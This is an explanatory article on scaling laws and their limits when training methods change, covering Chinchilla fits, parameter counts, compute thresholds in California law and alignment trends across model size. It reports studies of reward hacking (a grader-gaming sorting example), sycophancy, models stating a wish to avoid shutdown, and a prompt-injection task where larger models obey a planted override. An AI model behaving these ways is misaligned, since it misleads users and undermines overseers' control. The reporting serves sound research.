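# Limits of predicting AI models from smaller ones when the training method changes

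## What does it mean to predict a large model from smaller ones?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cost so much to train that a developer can usually afford only one attempt at its largest model. Developers therefore first train a series of much smaller models in the same way, measure how the results change with size, and extend the trend to the largest one. Outside researchers use the same method to predict what larger models will be able to do and how they will behave.

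These forecasts have been good for some results and poor for others. They also depend on the large model getting the same kind of training as the small ones. After 2024, developers changed the training from one generation of models to the next, and new failures appeared along with these changes.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. People have long measured a model's size by its number of parameters, though this number is now less informative than it was. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

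Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens more probable, which produces a base model. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the algorithm reinforces those that score well. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first on next-token prediction and then with reinforcement learning from human ratings, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

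Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The pretraining loss is the average over a large amount of unseen text, and lower is better. Some developers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain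 as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), defends judging a chatbot by how well it guesses the next word. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that the many other techniques in use mostly harness that intelligence.

### Fitting a curve and extending it

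A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a measured quantity, such as loss, to model size, data or computation. The best-known one comes from Google DeepMind's predecessor, DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They recorded the final loss of every run and fitted this formula to the results:

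L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can always name the next word of a text. The term with N is the extra loss that comes from having only so many parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from having trained on only so much text. Both shrink as N and D grow, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The five constants come from the data: a computer search adjusts them until the formula lies as close as possible to the measured losses, under a scoring rule that keeps a few odd runs from dominating the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues published these values:

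L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

To get a prediction, one enters the model's size and the amount of training text. The two models in this example both train on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation (6 × N × D) | 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.183 | 0.083 |
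| Extra loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | about 2.04 | about 1.94 |

Using ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute and lowers the loss by about 0.10, which reduces the perplexity from 7.7 to 6.9. Another tenfold increase on the same text would lower the loss by less than half as much, because each tenfold increase divides the size term by about 2.2 and doesn't change the other terms. By this formula, no model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens can reach a loss below about 1.85, however large it is.

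The 70 billion figure is the real extrapolation, since no model in the fit had more than about 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model, named it Chinchilla, and compared it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that was trained with about the same amount of computation but on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99, so Chinchilla should have done better despite being a quarter of the size, and it did. It predicted every part of a large collection of test texts better than Gopher, and it answered 67.6% of the questions in a broad exam-style test correctly, against Gopher's 60.0%. This is limited evidence, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge, because they had only two comparable runs at that scale.

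*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants using data reconstructed from a published chart, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The new constants put the two example models at about 2.07 and 1.97, with the same gap between them as before. The correction matters more for other uses of the formula, such as choosing how much text to train on. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the best ratio is about 70 tokens of text per parameter under the original constants and about 20 under the corrected ones, which is the ratio Chinchilla actually had.

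OpenAI's work on GPT-4 is the standard example of a successful forecast. The researchers fitted a simpler curve, with computation as the only input, to small models that had used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, they predicted the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was highly accurate.

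Tests of the Chinchilla formula have had less favorable results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grow as the gap in computation between the small runs and the large ones widens. In *Skaling* (2026), a version fitted only to runs that used little compute missed the losses of 112 runs that used much more by about 2.3% on average, while a newer formula missed by 0.6%. On a loss of 1.94, an error of 2.3% is about 0.045, nearly half the difference in loss between the 7 billion and 70 billion parameter models above. Even the 2.3% error is very good by the standards of forecasting in most fields.

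### One curve, one training regime

With only N and D in the formula, it is tempting to think that size and data are all that matter. They are all that varied. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the rest of the recipe much the same from run to run, so what they fitted has the form

y = f(size, data), for a fixed training regime

where y is whatever one wants to predict. A training regime is the kinds of training a model gets, in what proportions, on what tasks and with what rewards. Under a different regime there is a different f, and measurements from the old one do not supply its constants.

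OpenAI stated this condition when it described the GPT-4 forecast, saying the small models were "trained using the same methodology". The condition matters even within pretraining. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded from an earlier set of scaling laws that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They attribute part of the disagreement to the schedule by which adjustments to the parameters get smaller during training. The earlier team had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

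The general shape of the law also carries over from one body of text to another, but the constants need measuring again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, a public collection of web pages, and found an E of about 1.87 and an exponent of 0.35 for both terms. E should differ between bodies of text, since some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, but some of the difference must also come from the fitting error that Besiroglu and colleagues found, as their corrected E is 1.82. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4 and on computer code and came to nearly the same advice about dividing computation between parameters and text. That advice is stable because, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly depends on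 the budget when the exponents for size and text are about equal.

Post-training is a much larger change than a new schedule or a new collection of web pages, and the formula has no term for it. That omission hardly mattered for exam scores in 2023. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exams as a base model and again after reinforcement learning from human ratings, and the two versions did equally well on average. An accurate forecast of the base model's scores would therefore have predicted most of the finished model's performance on such exams.

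That is an observation about one model and one kind of post-training, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, recommends pretraining loss as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. But this independence also limits what pretraining loss can predict. Suppose a developer makes two products from one base model, one with light post-training and the other with months of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both have the same size, data and pretraining loss, so a curve with only those inputs can't predict any difference between them.

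### Loss, capability and behaviour

So far y has been the loss. But few people outside a laboratory care about loss itself, and the things they do care about are harder to predict.

Loss is easier to predict than capabilities because pretraining directly minimises it, and because it is an average over a huge number of tokens, so sudden gains and failures on particular kinds of text mostly cancel out. A capability is something a model can do when given a fair chance, such as solving a programming problem, and is usually measured by a test score. Averaging makes loss smooth, but it can also hide differences in capability. A model can improve its loss by getting better at punctuation and place names while its arithmetic stays the same. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), models with the same loss scored differently on tasks. The paper proposes giving more weight to the tokens that matter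 for the task in question.

OpenAI forecast one capability of GPT-4, its success rate on a set of short programming problems, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted the logarithm of the success rate, which changes with computation about as regularly as loss does. They also needed problems that every small model solved at least once in many tries, because they couldn't fit a curve to success rates of zero. The forecasts were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. On another task, which asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of its outcome, the smaller models had got worse with size, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

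Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on forecasts like the programming one and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. The remaining 61% may still be predictable, since a trend can be regular without being linear. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) credits Mayilvahanan and colleagues with a more encouraging result, that loss does correspond to capability, even across models of different sizes and designs, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. This is the fixed-regime condition again, and it suggests that capability is predictable roughly to the extent that the training stays the same.

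Behaviour is what a model tends to do when it could respond in several ways. Two models may be equally able to write an insult, or to admit that they do not know an answer, and differ greatly in how often they do so. Behaviour is harder to forecast than capability, partly because it has no expected direction of change. Pretraining lowers loss, and test scores mostly rise as a result, but a given behaviour may become more common with size, become rarer, or stay the same. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, found a negligible difference in toxicity between Chinchilla and Gopher, although Chinchilla was clearly the better model of text. They scored 25,000 samples from Chinchilla with an automatic classifier, as an earlier team had done for Gopher, and the averages were 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher. Knowing Chinchilla's loss in advance would not have helped to predict its toxicity.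 Behaviour also depends heavily on post-training, much of which is meant to shape it.

Reward hacking, the behaviour that matters most for what follows, is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Suppose a model must write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and an automatic grader tests the program on three lists. The model could write a program that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers, so that it passes every test even though it cannot sort.

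A passing score can mislead without any such trick. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. With most graders, a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem. Whether a model exploits this depends on whether it can find the loophole and whether its training has made it likely to use it. Capability alone is not enough to predict whether reward hacking will become more or less common, because a stronger model finds more loopholes but can also do the task properly more often, so it needs them less.

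After 2024, developers put far more effort into reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever behaviour scores highly. Pretraining then began to improve faster too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that since early 2026 the loss of OpenAI's base models on unseen code has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. With both stages of training changing, could anyone have predicted the new models' behaviours, particularly reward hacking, from trends fitted to older models of different sizes?

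## Why does parameter count no longer say how large a model is?

For years, parameter count was a reasonable way to rank models. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and GPT-3 was plainly better. Since then, developers have found several ways to improve a model without adding parameters, and a way to add parameters without greatly increasing the computation needed for each answer. Most leading developers have also stopped publishing parameter counts.

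### More text, fewer parameters

The first clear break was Chinchilla, which beat the much larger Gopher after training on about 20 tokens per parameter instead of about one.

Developers soon trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, mainly to save money after training. Hoffmann and colleagues had asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training computation, but a company also pays to run the model for its users. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training. Once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it saw in training, running it has taken as much computation as training it. For a popular product, it is therefore cheaper overall to train a smaller model on more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio recommends.

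Meta's openly released Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same parameter count, but Llama 3 70B took 7.5 times as much computation to train. Llama 2 70B, from 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 29 per parameter. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion, or about 214 per parameter. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, notes that a later version of the same size, Llama 3.3 70B, did better than the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks. Erdil puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed.

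In 2022, Chinchilla scored above 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 70 billion parameters. In 2024, a model with 3.8 billion did the same. That is a reduction of about 18-fold, which is large for two years. A popular statistic reported by Scientific American exaggerates the change. It gives 540 billion parameters for the smallest model to pass 60% in 2022, which implies a 142-fold reduction.

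### Total and active parameters

In an ordinary language model, called a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest part of most layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

A small set of parameters called the router chooses which experts to run. When a token reaches a layer, the model represents it as a long list of numbers. The router compares this list with a stored list for each expert and gives every expert a score. The layer then runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their results, giving more weight to the higher-scoring experts. This happens for each token at each layer. Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model, and developers have to stop it from sending most tokens to the same few experts.

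DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for any one token. In most of its layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token.

The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs and limits how much information it can store. The active count determines the computation per token, and therefore much of the speed and cost. Different tokens use different experts, so the other 634 billion parameters also contribute over a long text. Given the same training text, such a model should be better than a dense model with 37 billion parameters and worse than a dense one with 671 billion, but you can't tell from either count where in between it falls.

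### Distillation and longer reasoning

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, already trained model, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes a large amount of text and the student trains on it. If the developer has access to the teacher's internals, the student can also learn the probabilities the teacher gives to all possible next tokens, which carry more information than the single token that came next. Erdil thinks OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. If so, their abilities depend partly on the size of their teachers, which their own parameter counts don't include.

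The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek had built on V2.5, an older and smaller model. V3 is therefore an imperfect example of a model without reasoning training, because it learned indirectly from R1's reinforcement learning.

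A model can also do better with the same parameters by writing more before it answers. A reply with 20 times as many tokens takes roughly as much computation as a short reply from a model 20 times the size. In Epoch AI's benchmark runs, switching on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its output 10 to 20 times as long.

Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating training computation to benchmark score, using a family of models whose training computation was known. It then found the computation at which the curve reached o1's score and divided that by the computation GPT-4o had used. The ratio was about nine on a set of PhD-level science questions. Across other pairs of models and other science and mathematics tests, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about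 10. Yet the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training computation than their predecessors.

Based on the Claude models, reasoning training and longer answers seem to have contributed about equally to the gain. These numbers are rough, partly because OpenAI hasn't said which base models it used. The gain also varied across benchmarks and was essentially zero on about a tenth of them. But even a gain well below tenfold would be far too large to ignore when comparing models by size.

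### Estimates of frontier model sizes

OpenAI left the size of GPT-4 out of its technical report, citing competition and safety, and other leading developers have also kept their parameter counts secret. Outsiders have to estimate them from what they can observe, mostly prices and speeds.

Erdil estimates that GPT-4o has roughly 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as the original GPT-4, though he warns that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. He inferred this from the models' prices and speeds, after calculating how quickly and cheaply a given type of chip could run models of various sizes. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o, which was also two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and cost more than GPT-4o, which suggested about 400 billion parameters.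 By these estimates, the largest models had shrunk by close to a factor of ten. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters by then.

Erdil did not expect the shrinking to continue. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. New hardware also made larger models practical. According to *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a standard server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, so one to four such servers can run long reasoning on a model with 1 to 3 trillion parameters stored at one byte each. A single newer rack has 13.7 terabytes and can hold about 7 trillion parameters.

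Some 2026 estimates are consistent with a return to larger models. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from hardware costs and prices, guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. Nesov assumes one parameter in eight is active, which would make the total about 3.6 trillion, twice the usual figure for GPT-4.

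This guess isn't very stable. Nesov had earlier assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which comes to about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26, Nesov lowered the assumptions to 450 billion parameters, almost a third fewer, and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25. These estimates are good enough to show that sizes fell after GPT-4 and have probably risen since, but I would not fit a curve to them.

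### Other measures of size

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are both well documented, and which one ranks as larger depends on the measure of size. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model that Meta released in July 2024, five months before DeepSeek-V3.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training text | 15.6 trillion tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens |
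| Training computation (6 × active parameters × tokens) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Computation per token of output | 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP | 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP |

DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many total parameters as the Llama model, but about one-eleventh as many active parameters, and it was trained with about one-eleventh of the computation. The two models use about the same computation per answer if DeepSeek-V3's answer is 11 times as long. In DeepSeek's own tests, the models were level on MMLU, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1% on the PhD-level science questions, against 51.1% for the Llama model. A forecaster who used active parameters would have predicted the wrong order on the science questions. Using total parameters would have given the right order, but partly by luck, because total parameters don't reflect the distillation from R1.

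The number of active parameters helps estimate what a model costs to run, but it doesn't measure how much text the model trained on, how much it can store in its inactive experts, or how long it reasons.

Training computation depends on both the number of active parameters and the amount of training text, so it is the best simple replacement for parameter count when the training recipe stays the same. It doesn't account for better data or algorithms, or include the experiments that led to the recipe, and the count for a student model normally leaves out the computation used by its teacher. It is also often unknown. Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores for several models whose developers disclosed too little. Those estimates are reasonable for a database, but using them to show that computation predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

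Researchers try to account for better methods with "effective compute", the computation an older, fixed recipe would have needed to get the same result. The tenfold estimate for reasoning models is one example. The estimate depends on which result one chooses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its longest thinking budget, gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on the science questions. The hypothetical older model may also be impossible to build for lack of training text. Effective compute can't predict a model's scores when researchers calculate it from those scores, as Epoch AI did.

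Price per token is public, but it includes the developer's profit margin and depends on the hardware. A cheap model that writes 20 times as many tokens may cost more per answer than an expensive one. Prices for a given level of ability also fall quickly. Scientific American reports that the price of using a model that scores just over 60% on MMLU fell from about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents about two years later.

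### Training computation in law

Lawmakers also needed a measure of size and chose training computation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

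On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, some of them considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He later clarified that the figure includes post-training, as backslashN notes. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were probably exceptions that used more.

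The main duties in SB 53 don't apply to models below the threshold. A large developer must publish a safety framework for its frontier models, release a report with each new one, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. The law encourages incident reports about smaller models but does not require them. So even if Anthropic counts as a frontier developer because of Fable, it has no such duties for most of the models it released in 2026. McCandlish said the threshold had already excluded an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, from the rules.

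This gap was partly a political choice. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators excluded models below the threshold to answer the bill's opponents. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a large developer by regulation.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A threshold of 10^25 would cover Llama 3.1 405B but miss DeepSeek-V3. It might also need lowering again soon. Nesov estimates that the pretraining improvements of 2026 are equivalent to about a threefold increase in computation, and two threefold gains would offset nearly all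 of a tenfold reduction in the threshold.

Kaplan goes further, according to 机器之心, and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. He still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on single runs would miss much of that use.

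In November 2026 the Governor of California proposed baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California's existing law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training starts if the law will cover a model. A definition based on planned training computation would let them do so, but one based on benchmark scores would not, because scores require a model to test.

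## What did trends across model size show about alignment?

Parameter count is a poor way to compare models from different developers, but it is useful for comparing models within a family that one developer trained in the same way. In 2022 and 2023, several groups used such families to measure how alignment changes with size. A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developers and users intend, so the groups measured unintended behaviours such as flattering the user, repeating common falsehoods and obeying instructions planted in a document.

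The models in those studies are long obsolete. The results are still useful, because later and larger models show which of the trends continued.

### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described how loss falls predictably as models grow, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. In two of its examples, extending a straight line from the small models would have missed most of the gain. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved less than 1% of three-digit additions, while the 13-billion-parameter version solved 8% and the 175-billion version solved 80%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

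Some harmful behaviour changed more smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues found that text from Anthropic's models became steadily more toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable) as the models got larger. The Gopher team had found much the same. But Chinchilla, a better model than Gopher, was about as toxic, contrary to the obvious forecast that toxicity would rise as models improved.

Researchers can only fit a trend to behaviour they have chosen to test, so harmful abilities can develop unnoticed. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues gave Anthropic's models descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, a use of language models they opposed. Accuracy and racial bias both grew with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program built for the purpose. When the description mentioned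 race, the largest model's rate of wrongly predicting reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Before this experiment, there was little reason to test language models on this task.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered up to $100,000 for a task on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Entrants tested their questions on GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the same questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win with a quirk of GPT-3. The models in the contest were trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 operations.

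Eleven of the 99 entries won a $5,000 prize. None won a larger one, mainly because they didn't show convincingly enough that the failures would matter outside a test.

The winning tasks are easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. In Memo Trap, the model must give a famous saying an unusual ending. Larger models have memorised more sayings, and they gave the usual ending more often despite the instruction. Modus Tollens presents a valid argument of the form "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P" and asks whether the conclusion is correct. Small models almost always accepted the argument and large ones almost always rejected it, perhaps because the large models had learned to imitate a mistake people often make. However, the right answer to every question was yes, so the small models may have done well only because they were biased towards saying yes.

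McKenzie and colleagues also collected earlier examples, including one close to what people now mean by misalignment. OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 model for writing programs, wrote worse code when the code it was continuing contained subtle bugs. Larger versions wrote better code with or without the bugs, but the gap between the two conditions grew with size. The larger models could evidently write better code than they did after a buggy opening, since they did so after a clean one. Pretraining had taught them to continue a text in the way it began, and buggy code in the training data probably tends to be followed by more of it.

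In most of the families, the training method stayed the same while size and computation varied. Most trends also appeared in several families trained on different text. A forecaster in 2022 therefore had good reason to expect the next, larger models to do even worse.

### Trends that reversed

That forecast soon failed for most of the tasks. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all eleven on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. The organisers could test GPT-4 on only some of the tasks, and its results were different again.

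| Task | Trend in the contest | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap: give a famous saying an unusual ending | Worse with size | Slight recovery, but the largest model is still below the smallest | Worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Modus Tollens: accept a valid argument | Worse with size | Recovery, but the largest model is still below the smallest | Nearly perfect |
| Into the Unknown: pick the fact that adds new information | Worse with size | Worse with size | Good |
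| Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Worse with size | Strong recovery | Perfect |
| Repetitive Algebra: solve an equation after misleading examples | Mixed | Better with size | Nearly perfect |

Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that resembles the real one. Suppose the question is "A beagle is not a type of what?" and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". A small model guesses and is right half the time. A medium-sized model has learned that beagles are dogs but overlooks the "not", so it picks "dog" and does worse than guessing. A large enough model handles the negation and gets the answer right. This would explain why a trend can reverse, but McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew how to predict the model size at which performance on a given task would start to improve.

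The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, performance no longer fell steadily with model size on any of the four tasks where it had declined. When the example included step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size scored almost perfectly on Modus Tollens. A forecast based on the original prompts would have been wrong for the same models on a slightly different test.

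GPT-4 is weaker evidence about the effect of size than PaLM. McKenzie and colleagues weren't sure whether it belonged to the same series as GPT-3, and they had no details of how OpenAI had trained the versions they received results for. GPT-4's gains could have come from size, better data or a change of training method.

Some trends also reversed for the worse. In Prompt Injection, the model must repeat or capitalise a series of sentences, the last of which is an instruction, such as a command to ignore what came before. Models improved up to about 10^21 operations as they learned to copy the sentences. Beyond that they got worse, apparently because they had become good enough at following instructions to obey the planted one. Someone with only the smaller models would have forecast steady progress on a serious security problem for any chatbot with access to private data. The scoring may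 exaggerate the decline, because it uses probabilities, which penalises a model for becoming more confident in a wrong answer.

The worst Prompt Injection results came from large models that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained further on human judgements of their answers. Larger base models repeated common misconceptions more often, but McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reversed this trend. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, who built human preferences into pretraining and got a much better toxicity trend. A forecast from ordinary base models would have underestimated prompt injection failures and overestimated misconceptions and toxicity.

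### Flattery, shutdown and human feedback

Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, led a study that varied post-training as well as size. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), he and his colleagues had a language model write 154 sets of test questions. They gave these to Anthropic models of several sizes that had received different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

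Some of the questions test for sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. For example, a user might say they support a policy and ask for the model's opinion of it, and researchers can check whether the opinion changes when the user claims the opposite view. Larger models were more sycophantic. Models with more human-feedback training were more likely to state a wish to avoid being shut down, although this is weak evidence of what a model would do if someone tried to shut it down.

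McKenzie and colleagues also note that human-feedback training pushed the models towards liberal answers to political questions, and that this bias grew with model size. A forecaster who had measured the training's effect only on small models would have underestimated it for large ones.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, later used the same questions on a much larger set of models. They trained 255 base models with no post-training, 85 on each of three collections of text, using between 10^18 and 10^20 operations per model. They grouped the questions into five kinds of risk and recorded the average probability that a model gave to the risky answers.

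Models' agreement with statements about self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence rose with computation, while their agreement with statements about scheming stayed almost flat. Agreement with statements about incorrigibility, or resistance to correction, was nearly flat in models trained on one text collection and fell in models trained on the other two, by at most 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation.

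These changes are tiny. The averages all lie between about 49% and 53%, and random yes-or-no answers would score 50%. Even if the steepest fall continued from 10^20 to 10^25 operations, it would total only about two percentage points. The largest of these models was also trained with about 25,000 times less computation than PaLM, so many of them may have been too weak for their answers to mean much.

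The results don't conflict with the earlier finding about shutdown, because that finding came from human-feedback training, which these models never had. Held and colleagues conclude that pretraining alone doesn't seem to produce scheming or incorrigibility, and that some additional pressure would be needed to produce them. Post-training is the obvious candidate, but they left its effects to future work, so their curves are a poor guide to how a finished chatbot will behave.

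### Four Claude models in 2026

As recently as 2025, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) cited the older results on bias and falsehood as signs that misalignment may grow with scale. In December 2026, Kaplan published a trend in the opposite direction. He compared four Claude models that had entered post-training together, using an automated audit that scores misaligned behaviour. Lower scores are better. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 gives these figures:

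| Model, from weakest base to strongest | Misaligned-behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The score falls by 16% from Haiku to Fable, and more than half of that fall comes between Sonnet and Opus. With only four models, the scores would come out in exactly this order one time in 24 even if the strength of the base model had no effect.

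This is still the most relevant of these comparisons to current models, because it comes closest to varying the base model while keeping modern post-training the same. The post-training may have differed somewhat, since models that enter it together can still receive different amounts.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that a stronger base generalises better from alignment training. He is more worried about reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with automatic scoring), and a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to pursue high scores by bad means. Kaplan used the audit to argue against limiting pretraining alone, because developers might respond by putting weaker bases through more reinforcement learning. The audit supports that argument only indirectly, because it compares stronger and weaker bases,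 and the argument also depends on the effect of changing the amount of reinforcement learning.

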